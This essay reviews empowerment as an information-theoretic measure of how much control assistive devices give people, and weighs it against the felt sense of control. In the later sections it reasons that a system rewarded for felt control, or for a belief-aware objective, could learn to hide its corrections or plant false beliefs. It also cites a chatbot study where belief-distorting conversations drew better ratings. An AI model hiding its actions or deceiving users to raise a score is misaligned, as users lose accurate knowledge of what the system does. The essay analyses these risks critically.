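Mutual information depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Someone who always does the same thing transmits nothing, since an observer already knows the action. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing among the actions could produce, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

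empowerment = maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

A can be a single action or a sequence of several, and S is the state some fixed number of steps later.

Effective empowerment is the mutual information given how the person actually acts, rather than the maximum over all the ways they could act. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, trace the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. A hiker at the peak of a mountain could go down any of several trails, so their empowerment is high even if they stay where they are. Their effective empowerment is high only if they take different trails on different occasions.

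### An example with four targets

Suppose that a person uses a joystick to move a cursor to one of four targets, and that the "action" is aiming at one of them. Without help, they reach the target they aim at 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Because the targets are interchangeable, the maximum occurs when the person aims at each one equally often. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 2 bits. For someone who knows the aim, the remaining uncertainty is:

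−0.7 × log2 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 × log2 0.1 = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

Empowerment is the difference, 0.64 bits. If software corrects the input so that the person succeeds 95% of the time, and the remaining misses are again spread evenly, uncertainty falls to 0.37 bits and empowerment rises to 1.63 bits.

Now suppose the software ignores the joystick and always moves the cursor to target 2, because it expects the person to want that one. An observer knows where the cursor will end up without knowing the person's aim, so learning the aim reduces no uncertainty.

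| System | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty once the aim is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Correction to 95% | 2 bits | 0.37 bits | 1.63 bits |
| Always drives to target 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The system that always drives to target 2 succeeds whenever the person wants target 2. If they want it 70% of the time, they succeed as often as they would without help, but their empowerment is 0 instead of 0.64 bits. If they want it 98% of the time, they succeed more often than with the correction that gives them 1.63 bits.

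Empowerment can also be high when the person never succeeds. Suppose a joystick is wired wrongly, so that the cursor always goes to the target after the one the person aims at. An observer who knows about the wiring can tell the aim from the outcome every time, so empowerment is 2 bits, but the person never reaches the target they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that such rewiring leaves the information between a person's goal and the result unchanged. A person who noticed the pattern could aim one target earlier and succeed every time. The 2 bits describe what the person could achieve after learning the new wiring, so they may mean little for someone who can't learn it.

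Success rates alone do not determine empowerment either, because it matters where the misses go. If every miss in the unaided case landed on the next target along, an observer could infer more from each outcome, and the person would have at least 1.12 bits instead of 0.64. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a formula for the least information that is possible with N equally wanted goals and an error rate e:

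minimum information = log2 N − h(e) − e × log2(N − 1)

The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the attempt fails. With four goals, the formula gives 0.64 bits at a 30% error rate and 1.63 bits at 5%. Evenly spread misses are the worst case.

Effective empowerment also depends on how often the person wants each target. For someone who wants target 2 in 70% of attempts and each of the others in 10%, correction raises it from about 0.40 to 1.07 bits. For someone who always wants target 2, it is zero with or without correction. This is odd if effective empowerment is supposed to measure control, because that person may be getting exactly what they want by their own effort.

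### What a person perceives and what they feel

None of these formulas includes felt control, so two people who both reach 95% of their targets get the same empowerment estimate, 1.63 bits, even if one feels in control and the other feels that the machine has taken over.

The 2005 definition does include perception, since the channel ends at the agent's own sensor rather than at the state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire, which a neurosurgeon can see. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. By the same reasoning, a robot arm that a person moves but can neither see nor feel would give them no empowerment.

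However, a person can perceive a result without experiencing it as their own. The second user in the example sees the cursor reach the target as clearly as the first does. The sensor in the formula could also be a camera connected to a computer, which nobody would think has a sense of agency. Many later researchers replace the sensor reading with the state of the world, so the person no longer even has to be able to perceive the result.

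*Keep Your Options Open* (2008) explains that empowerment disregards how an agent actually behaves, and compares this to removing whatever controls the body and studying the "empty shell" that remains. If someone stopped steering because they no longer felt in control, their effective empowerment would fall but their empowerment would stay the same.

### Command or intention

The comparison with an empty shell is hard to apply to a person with a tremor, because it is unclear whether the tremor belongs to the shell or to what controls it. In the four-target example, the action was aiming at a target, so the hand's errors occurred inside the channel. An engineer might instead start the channel at the joystick, since the computer records the joystick's movements but not the person's intention.

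The result changes if the estimate starts at the joystick. Without correction, the software carries out every command exactly, so four possible commands give 2 bits. This is the maximum for four targets, so correction can't increase it. An estimate that treats the person as perfectly precise will therefore show no benefit from software that raises their success rate from 70% to 95%, and it may show a loss.

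To see how large the loss can be, suppose the software tracks the person's eyes with a camera and can usually tell which target they want. Without help, 30 in every 100 commands point to the wrong target. The software redirects 25 of these to the right one, misses the other 5, and never alters a correct command. The person wants each of the four targets equally often.

| Where the channel starts | No help | With help |
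|---|---|---|
| The intended target | 0.64 bits | 1.63 bits |
| The command, as the person normally uses the joystick | 2 bits | 0.79 bits |
| The command, if it had no connection with the intention | 2 bits | 0.05 bits |

Correction ties the outcome more closely to the person's intention and less closely to their command. In normal use, a command for target 2 now leads to target 2 only 75% of the time, because the software redirects most mistaken commands.

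The bottom row comes closest to what Klyubin and colleagues mean by empowerment. To make sure they measure the effect of actions, they suppose that the actions are chosen at random, independently of everything else. If the joystick moved at random while the person looked at the target they wanted, most commands would point to a different target and the software would usually override them, so the joystick would have almost no effect. The 0.79 bits in normal use arise mostly because the person's intention guides both the hand and, through the camera, the software. Anyone who estimates effective empowerment from records of use could mistake this agreement between hand and software for the hand's influence.

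Looking at a target is arguably also an action, and if the estimate included eye movements, the person would regain the influence that the joystick had lost. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information between a goal and the outcome cannot exceed empowerment, but they assume that the goal affects the outcome only through the person's actions. An assistant breaks that assumption when it reads the goal from a signal the estimate leaves out. This is why 1.63 bits can pass from intention to outcome in the example, although the joystick has a capacity of only 0.05 bits.

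Tremor can raise effective empowerment when the channel starts at the command. Without help, 2 bits pass from the joystick to the cursor, but only 0.64 of them concern the target the person wanted. The other 1.36 bits are hand errors that the software carried out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same division in general terms and call the part that the goal does not explain "goal-blind influence". Removing the tremor would remove this part, so an assistant trained to maximise effective empowerment from the command might learn to leave the tremor in.

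### Which outcome counts

An empowerment estimate depends as much on where the channel ends as on where it starts. In the earlier example, a man with a tremor aims a gripper at one of two cups 50° apart. If his aim is equally likely to be off by any angle up to 20° either way, only a quarter of his attempts come within the 5° he needs to grasp the cup he wants, and the rest leave him with nothing. The information between the cup he wants and what he ends up holding is then 0.25 bits. It rises to 1 bit when software steers the gripper to the cup nearest his aim.

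But even without the correction, an observer could have told which cup he wanted from the arm's direction alone, because a 20° error never makes his aim ambiguous. The arm's direction carries 1 bit of information about his choice with or without help. Software that uses only his command can't add information about his intention beyond what the command contains. It can use that information to produce the result he wants, but an estimate will show this improvement only if it is based on what he is holding.

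An estimate that covers every detail of the arm's movement would probably show a loss, since he can no longer choose among many slightly different paths. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an extreme case. One interface lets a person flip any of seven switches unrelated to their four possible goals, but stops them from reaching the goals. Another freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. Over three steps, the first interface gives 9 bits of empowerment and the second gives 3.7, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first, even though it is useless to the person.

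They also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal. Even there, the situation with the highest empowerment had the most information about the goal in only 57.8% of environments. Ji and colleagues find that in continuous settings, which include most movements of a robot arm, a situation can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give an agent almost no advantage in adapting to a new task.

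Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that refers to goals directly. For each goal a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried. Their answer uses a model of how the person behaves, which can include limits on what they know and how well they act. They combine the probabilities as follows:

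power = log2 of the sum of (chance of reaching each goal)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that certain results count for more than uncertain ones, and they suggest a value of 2. Leaving out their discount for results that come later, the four-target example gives these values:

| System | Information from intention to outcome | Power |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.64 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Correction to 95% | 1.63 bits | 1.85 bits |
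| Always drives to target 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always goes to the next target | 2 bits | No finite value, as no goal is reachable |

This solves the problem of the wrongly wired joystick only if the model assumes that the person keeps aiming as before. The result also depends on including the tremor in the model. If the model assumes the person's hand is always accurate, power without help is 2 bits and correction again appears to add nothing. Neither power nor empowerment includes a term for how much control the person feels.

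### Dropped commands

Empowerment depends on which differences between actions still affect the result. In the dot-steering task of Wen and colleagues, the program ignored about 42% of key presses in assisted trials, but that percentage does not measure how much empowerment participants lost.

Suppose the dot is heading to the left of the square, and a student can press the left key, press the right key, or press nothing. Without help, these choices lead to three different courses, so a single step has a capacity of log2 3, or 1.58 bits. With help, the program ignores the left key in this position, so pressing left has the same result as pressing nothing. Two courses remain, and the capacity is 1 bit.

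This capacity doesn't depend on how often the student presses the wrong key. The program might drop none of a careful student's presses and half of a careless student's, but both students lose the same 0.58 bits. A program that ignored half of all presses at random would reduce the capacity further, to 0.58 bits, because the student could never be sure that a press would work.

These figures cover one step, starting at the command. They could not start at the intention, because the experiment had only one square. Every student had the same goal in every trial, so the outcome could carry no information about which goal they had. The same applies to the tracking task of Ueda and colleagues and to the robot-arm trials in which Collier and colleagues set the assistance level. Such experiments can show how correction affects success and felt control, but testing whether outcomes reflect people's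 intentions under correction requires those intentions to vary.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Researchers have also used empowerment to train assistants that try to increase the influence of the person they are helping. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) wrote that their method was, to their knowledge, the first to apply the idea successfully with real users. They wanted to avoid guessing people's goals, because an assistant that guesses wrongly can make things worse.

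In the first test, four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. Only the assistant could move the blocks.

| Assistant | Simulated person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
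| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the assistant that inferred the person's goal guessed wrong, it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The assistant that increased empowerment took longer but always left a way through. To estimate empowerment, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. They assumed that the person could step onto any free neighbouring square, which in effect treated the user as perfectly precise. This did no harm here because the simulated person always moved as intended, but the same estimate would miss the benefit of correcting imprecise input.

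This calculation was too slow for the second test, in which people played the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander with a copilot, so Du and colleagues used a proxy for empowerment. From each state, they simulated ten random sequences of commands and calculated the variance of the spacecraft's final positions, a measure of how spread out they were. They added a small bonus for high variance to the copilot's usual reward for landing successfully.

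Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. If a player can choose between two places 10 metres apart, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. With four places 1 metre apart, the variance is 1.25 but the empowerment is 2 bits. Random disturbances also increase the variance without giving the player more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance as a proxy for empowerment assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

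Twenty people played 50 games with the copilot that received the bonus and 50 with one that did not, without learning how the two copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. Afterwards, they rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | With the bonus | Without the bonus | p after correction for multiple comparisons |
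|---|---|---|---|
| They had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |

The statement about sufficient control comes close to measuring felt control. The difference of 1.1 points is fairly large and would have been significant without the statistical correction (p = 0.025), so the result is promising but not secure. People may have judged their control sufficient because they landed more often. Since both conditions included a copilot, the ratings cannot show whether either copilot made people feel more in control than flying alone.

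Players' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus kept the lander more stable but left them less control over its left and right thrusters. Most of them could use the added stability, because a slower and steadier craft is easier to guide to a landing place. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, however, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still drift to many positions, but the player wanted to land.

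### Later assistants

More recent work mostly uses effective empowerment, which is easier to estimate than a maximum over all possible behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a way to estimate a similar quantity in complicated settings by learning a compact description of which future states tend to follow from a person's actions. The method outperformed earlier ones on artificial test problems and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

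An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

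Depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant aimed to increase the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it pursued the user's inferred goal. The 96% figure occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place. A random assistant is a questionable baseline because it may free a trapped bystander by accident. In one layout, the trained assistant counted as disempowering the bystander only because it didn't move a box that already blocked the way.

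The paper also confuses the two kinds of empowerment. Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment by how people actually behave, but then write that someone locked in a room with a key has more of it than someone without one, even if the person with the key chooses not to leave. This example describes empowerment rather than effective empowerment, because an unused key has no influence on what happens. All the people in the experiments were simulated, so there was no felt control to measure.

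In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant with real people, who used it to write code rather than control movement. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to suggest only text that is easy to predict. They reason that when a programmer types routine code, it carries little information into the future because it is easy to guess. If the assistant writes that part and stops, the programmer can focus on decisions that matter.

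For each piece of training text, the method uses a language model to select the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Mathematically, an action can't carry more information into later states than there was uncertainty about the action, so easily predicted text has low effective empowerment. But text that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily have high effective empowerment. A typing error, for example, is hard to predict but may have no lasting influence. A version for joysticks would have the same problem with tremor, which is unpredictable but involuntary.

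Eighteen programmers used Empower and an ordinary language model for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Empower | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
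| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |

All the differences in preference and use that Ellis and colleagues tested were significant except the one in relevance (p = 0.24). They attribute the preference to training the assistant to stop when it is unsure what the programmer will type next. But its suggestions were also about half as long and less frequent, and people might prefer any assistant that interrupts them less. Comparing it with an ordinary model that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would help separate these explanations.

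The assistant also leaves the programmers' typing unchanged and lets them reject its suggestions, which is seldom possible when software corrects a joystick many times a second. None of the reported results is a rating of how much control the programmers felt they had. Their preference cannot be used as such a rating, because the people who pushed a powered wheelchair also rated constant help highly while reporting a weaker sense of agency.

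## Whether control that a person does not feel should count

An engineer who judges or trains an assistive device by empowerment has in effect decided that felt control doesn't matter.

### Four rules and four cases

An engineer could count capacity alone, meaning the most influence a person's actions could have, or count only the influence the person exercises, which is called effective empowerment. The engineer could also calculate capacity from what people believe their actions do, or weight it by felt control, for instance by multiplying capacity in bits by a rating from 0 to 1. Researchers already estimate capacity and exercised influence. The weighted rule is hypothetical, although Falcone's simulated controller came close to it by favouring both success and signs of embodiment.

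These rules give different results for the cursor with four targets. When control is real, software corrects the person's aim so that they hit the target they want 95% of the time, which gives 1.63 bits. When control is not real, the cursor goes to target 2 whatever the person does. Suppose that felt control is 0.9 for people who feel in control and 0.2 for people who don't, and that people who feel in control of the unresponsive cursor think it works like the responsive one.

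| Control | Capacity alone | Exercised influence | Believed capacity | Capacity × felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and felt | 1.63 bits | 1.63 bits | 1.63 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Real but unfelt | 1.63 bits | 1.63 or 0 bits | 1.63 or 0 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Felt but unreal | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.63 bits | 0 bits |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If control means believed capacity, someone who wrongly believes their joystick works can have full control, and people do make this mistake. Nakashima and Kumada's participants rated their control at about 6 out of 10 when their key press had no effect. *BCI and a user's judgment of agency* (Vlek, van Acken and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar illusion with a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that turns measured brain activity into commands. In a pilot experiment, six students thought they were moving a virtual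 hand by imagining movements of their own. They were actually watching films that matched their instructions 90% of the time, but they rated their control at 5 out of 7 on average.

People can have real control without feeling it in two quite different ways. One person thinks the cursor ignores the joystick and always pushes the joystick the same way, so exercised influence and believed capacity are both zero. Another person knows that the cursor responds and usually hits whichever target they choose, but experiences the movement as the machine's. This second person gets 1.63 bits under both rules.

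### The incentive to hide corrections

A good reason to count capacity alone is that a device cannot raise a person's capacity merely by changing how the control feels. Felt control can rise while a system ignores commands, as it did in Wen and colleagues' dot-steering task when the response was slow. It also rose slightly when Nakashima and Kumada made a circle flash in response to a key press that did nothing else. A system rewarded for felt control could learn to ignore commands and add such flashes. This is an inference from participants' ratings, since neither experiment trained a system on them.

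Multiplying felt control by capacity reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose one program corrects the cursor to 95% success, which gives a capacity of 1.63 bits, but its corrections are easy to notice and felt control is only 0.5. Its score is 1.63 × 0.5, or 0.82 bits. Another program reaches only 80% success, which gives 0.96 bits, but its corrections are hidden well enough that felt control is 0.9. It scores 0.86 bits, so a designer who followed the weighted rule would choose it, although users would miss their target four times as often. The numbers are invented, and more frequent misses would probably lower felt control somewhat. But any rule that trades capacity against felt control allows some loss of capacity in exchange for a stronger feeling of control.

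Some changes improve both performance and felt control. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a study in which people steered a humanoid robot through a BCI. They steered it faster and felt more in control when they heard footsteps in time with its steps. Rewarding felt control would favour both the useful footsteps and the useless flash, whereas measuring performance or capacity could distinguish them.

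Vlek and colleagues suggest that even a mistaken sense of agency could have benefits. Learning to use a BCI is difficult, and beginners who think they are succeeding may persist through the stage when they do not yet know what works. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and false feedback could also teach people the wrong technique.

Research on chatbots offers some evidence that approval can reward the wrong behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Developers often train assistants on human preferences, which could encourage this behaviour. The finding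 is a correlation among people who chose to give feedback, and a thumbs-up does not measure felt control, so the study supports the worry about joysticks only by analogy.

A feeling of greater agency can also keep people using a system that fails them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users through diaries, interviews and observation. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had made her more capable overall. Beacock and colleagues warn that such perceived gains may not produce material effects or lasting capacity. However, by agency they mean a general sense of what one can do, which they distinguish from the sense of agency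 over a particular action.

Disputes about measurement are another reason to leave felt control out of the score. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, a computer that also pulled on people's hands greatly lowered their agency ratings but hardly changed their time estimates, which are used to measure intentional binding. Weighting the score by the ratings would have removed most of their capacity from it, while weighting it by intentional binding would have removed almost none. Until researchers agree on what each method measures, the choice of method could affect the score more than the device does.

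Felt control also differs in scope from empowerment, which it would be used to weight. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* distinguishes the sense of agency, which accompanies an actual event, from beliefs about what one could do. A person who has never tried to lift a weight may believe they could, but they have a sense of agency over lifting it only when they actually lift it. Empowerment covers all the actions open to a person, including those they never take. A rating of one completed reach gives little information about the other reaches, whereas a belief can concern all of them.

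### Control that goes unused

Suppose a program has always driven the cursor to target 2. A technician updates it so that it follows the user's aim and succeeds 95% of the time, but forgets to tell the user. The user still thinks the joystick does nothing and always pushes it towards target 2 out of habit. Capacity has risen from 0 to 1.63 bits, but the user's exercised influence is still 0 bits, because an observer can predict the command without knowing what the user wants.

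If the technician now explains the update, the user can start choosing targets. A measure of capacity alone shows no gain from the explanation, because the device has not changed. This is a serious defect in a measure meant to guide help for people, because telling them what a device can do is sometimes the most useful way to help them.

Exercised influence does reflect the explanation, but it does not distinguish resignation from contentment. Like the resigned user, a contented user who knows the joystick works and always wants target 2 gives the same command every time and gets 0 bits. But if they wanted target 3, the contented user would aim at it, while the resigned user would push the joystick the same way as before.

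This difference depends on belief, and neither user needs to feel that they caused the cursor's movement. After the explanation, the resigned user might still feel that the machine is moving the cursor and yet reach every target they want. If the technician had instead made the usual movement to target 2 feel more like the user's own action, without correcting the belief that they had no choice of target, the user would have kept giving the same command. Feelings can still matter indirectly, because someone who never feels in control may conclude that the joystick doesn't work and stop trying. An empowerment measure should then count the lost opportunities, which it can do by accounting for the belief and the resulting behaviour.

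The example rests on definitions rather than an experiment, but Sharma and colleagues reach a related position. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This can happen while the person's capacities remain intact. For example, someone who could have written their own public comment about clearing a forest might ask an AI to draft it, then submit the draft although it misstates their view.

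Sharma and colleagues' definition counts any false belief as a loss, which is more than the dead joystick case requires. A user who thinks the software removes 20% of their error when it removes 30% may act exactly as a better-informed user would. A measure of control should count a false belief only when it would change which outcomes the person could bring about.

### An objective that models what people know

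Believed capacity goes wrong because it uses the person's beliefs to predict both what they will do and what will happen as a result. It is better to predict the person's actions from their beliefs and the results from how the device really works. The measure of power that Heitzig and Potham propose allows this, because its model of human behaviour can include what people know or expect of the AI. The measure is part of an objective for AI systems meant to preserve human empowerment without guessing a person's goal.

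The formula for power from the four-target example distinguishes cases that capacity alone does not. For the user who thinks the joystick doesn't work, the chance of success is 95% if they want target 2 and about 1.7% if they want any one of the others.

| User | Capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor responds, but the user thinks the joystick is dead | 1.63 bits | −0.15 bits |
| Cursor responds, and the user knows it | 1.63 bits | 1.85 bits |
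| Cursor always goes to target 2, but the user thinks it responds | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The explanation is now worth 2 bits, and the illusion of control is worth nothing. The negative value arises because the formula penalises unreliable outcomes, and even target 2 is not certain.

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people in a way that protects those who have least:

combined power = −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξ × each person's power)

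The number ξ sets how strongly the objective penalizes inequality. If ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, combined power is 0. If one of them loses that bit, combined power stays below 0 however much the other gains. The full objective also adds up power over time and gives higher scores to more certain outcomes.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a robot with this objective does at least as well, and usually better, if it commits in advance to how it will behave, because people can plan around a rule they know. For an assistive arm, the rule might be that it always goes to the cup nearest the user's aim. A robot that only maximised empowerment would not have this reason to announce the rule, because its calculation doesn't include what people believe. Rewarding a robot for felt control could even give it a reason to keep the rule secret. But the proof assumes a single, perfectly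 rational person who believes every commitment the robot makes, and real users may misunderstand or forget an announcement.

The model of human error also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If a user presses the wrong button one time in ten, a robot that acts on a single press does what the user wants 90% of the time. If it acts only after a second press confirms the choice, and otherwise starts again, this rises to about 99%. With a penalty of 1% for each step of delay, Heitzig and Potham calculate that asking once is best. They note that a robot maximising empowerment would not ask, because it would not expect mistakes.

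Including beliefs creates a different incentive to deceive. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if true beliefs would make people's goals harder to reach. They suggest a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs and the robot's model of human behaviour. As described, the penalty concerns beliefs about other people, so it would not obviously stop a device from hiding its corrections. If users who knew about the corrections fought them and missed more often, the device could score higher on the objective by hiding them. This last step is an inference, but it suggests that counting beliefs only for their effect on success does not guarantee honesty.

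Heitzig and Potham derive these behaviours from simplified examples, without human participants. Results on a real device would depend on how well it models the user. The simple model they sketch derives a person's beliefs about the robot from a record of the robot's commitments, so it would not by itself account for a user who still thinks the joystick is dead. A designer would have to add that possibility and find a way to detect it, perhaps by checking whether the user gives the same command in every situation.

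### Using control without feeling like its author

None of these changes affects the remaining case, in which a user knows how the software corrects the joystick, aims at whichever target they want and hits it 95% of the time, but still does not feel that the movement is theirs. This user has the same capacity, exercised influence, believed capacity and power as someone who feels fully in control. Only the weighted rule gives this user a lower score, so defending that rule requires arguing that feeling like the author of one's actions matters even when it changes nothing else.

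Feeling in control probably matters to many people. Moore cites Ben Shneiderman's long-standing rule of interface design that users strongly desire the sense that they are in charge of a system. Pagliari and colleagues describe the sense of agency as a cornerstone of human experience and note that a deficient one accompanies depression and schizophrenia. That association does not show that a corrected joystick harms anyone's mental health. But a person who eats every meal with an arm that feels like somebody else's may reasonably regard this as a loss, even if the arm always delivers the food.

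Interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?* suggest that users often feel they caused a result when the device does what they had in mind and they see it as a tool that could not have acted without them. Doing the mental work was not enough to produce this feeling. One user said, "I can make a machine do it." If this holds for corrected joysticks, skilled users who don't feel they caused the result may be fairly rare. One reason to doubt this is that Collier and colleagues' participants reported less control at high assistance levels, even though the arm reliably headed for the can.

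A low rating of control can also be accurate. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven participants reported only partial or low control over their actions, and one was unsure whether the computer had sometimes acted instead. When software interprets a noisy signal, such doubts may be correct. An experimenter would have to measure actual control before concluding from a low rating that a person had control but did not feel it.

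### Whether responsibility requires the feeling

Authorship might also matter because people are responsible for what they do. Pagliari and colleagues say that self-agency is central to society as a basis for legal responsibility and fair reward. This connection is harder to apply to actions performed with BCIs. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018) observe that these actions seem to differ from ordinary ones, because a computer directed by brain activity carries them out through a machine.

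Vlek and colleagues worry that users may misjudge their own part in what a device does. In their example, Frank imagines moving his left hand so that a robot hand will pass someone a cup of coffee. He performs the mental task correctly, but the device malfunctions and the coffee burns the other person. Frank may think he lost concentration, feel guilty and pay for the damage. His mistaken account could also count against him in court, since criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Users can also make the opposite mistake and cause an event without recognising that they did.

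These examples show that errors about authorship have consequences, but they are a poor argument for making responsibility depend on the feeling. If it did, Frank would be liable for something the machine did because he feels responsible for it, and a user who felt no responsibility would be excused for harm they had intended. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World (2021)*, an editorial on technology ethics, hints at how this could go wrong. It reports a German survey with strong support for holding BCI users responsible for what they do through the device. According to another study by the same researchers, users apparently tend to deny responsibility for actions that fail or cause harm.

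Other writers on BCIs base responsibility on the person's relation to the device. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review of the debate, reports that some compare users to drivers or dog owners, who answer for things they do not fully control. Others would treat an unintended movement as a flaw in the device. *Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that people can judge a user's guilt without first establishing whether the device decoded the user's intentions correctly. On this view, acting through a BCI is morally similar to acting through any other complicated tool.

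Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, distinguishes between experiencing something as one's own action and its actually being one. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred Mele, he holds that an action is intentional only if it matches what the person intended and the person guides how it unfolds. If someone flips a switch to light a room and it turns on the heating instead, they flipped the switch intentionally but did not intentionally turn on the heating. Similarly, a BCI could pick up one of several movements that a user is imagining and carry out the wrong one, in which case the user would have acted voluntarily but without intending the result.

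Mehta's conditions can be applied to a corrected joystick, though this goes beyond the paper. When a user wants target 3 and the cursor goes there, the result matches the intention. If the software did most of the steering, it is less clear whether the user guided the movement, and the answer may depend on whether they could have stopped the cursor or changed target on the way. Both conditions concern what the user intended and controlled, and neither requires a feeling of authorship.

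Giving orders is a useful comparison. Didion and colleagues cite an experiment by Caspar and others in which people felt more agency over an outcome when they acted themselves than when they told somebody else to act. Few people would conclude that giving an order makes someone less responsible for its foreseeable results. If anything, a weak sense of agency is a reason to remind people of their responsibility, because they might otherwise take less care. None of these sources tests whether feeling less agency makes people less careful with devices that correct their input.

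This question matters most where the law requires people to act for themselves. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* considers whether a completely paralysed person could use a BCI to meet the requirement of self-administration in assisted dying. Physical control is a safeguard in such cases because it helps ensure that the decision is the person's own. A device that produced a convincing but false feeling of authorship would defeat that safeguard. If the person did not recognise the device's output as their own, that would be a strong reason to stop and check whether it was.

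Felt control can therefore deserve attention without being part of an empowerment estimate. A designer can report the two side by side, for instance as 1.63 bits of empowerment and felt control of 0.2. Multiplying them gives about 0.33 bits, but a device with 0.37 bits of empowerment and felt control of 0.9 gets the same score. The combined score doesn't show that users need to feel more in control of the first device, while the second needs to follow their input better.

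Separate figures would also help designers find changes that improve one figure without worsening the other. Inui and Ryu's soft guide, for example, strengthened the sense of agency compared with the rigid one without reducing accuracy. When improving one does worsen the other, users may disagree about which matters more. The people who pushed a powered wheelchair liked constant help even though it weakened their sense of agency, while someone who depends on an assistive arm every day might prefer to miss the cup more often and feel that each reach was their own. Users can make that choice only if they can tell how much the device corrects.
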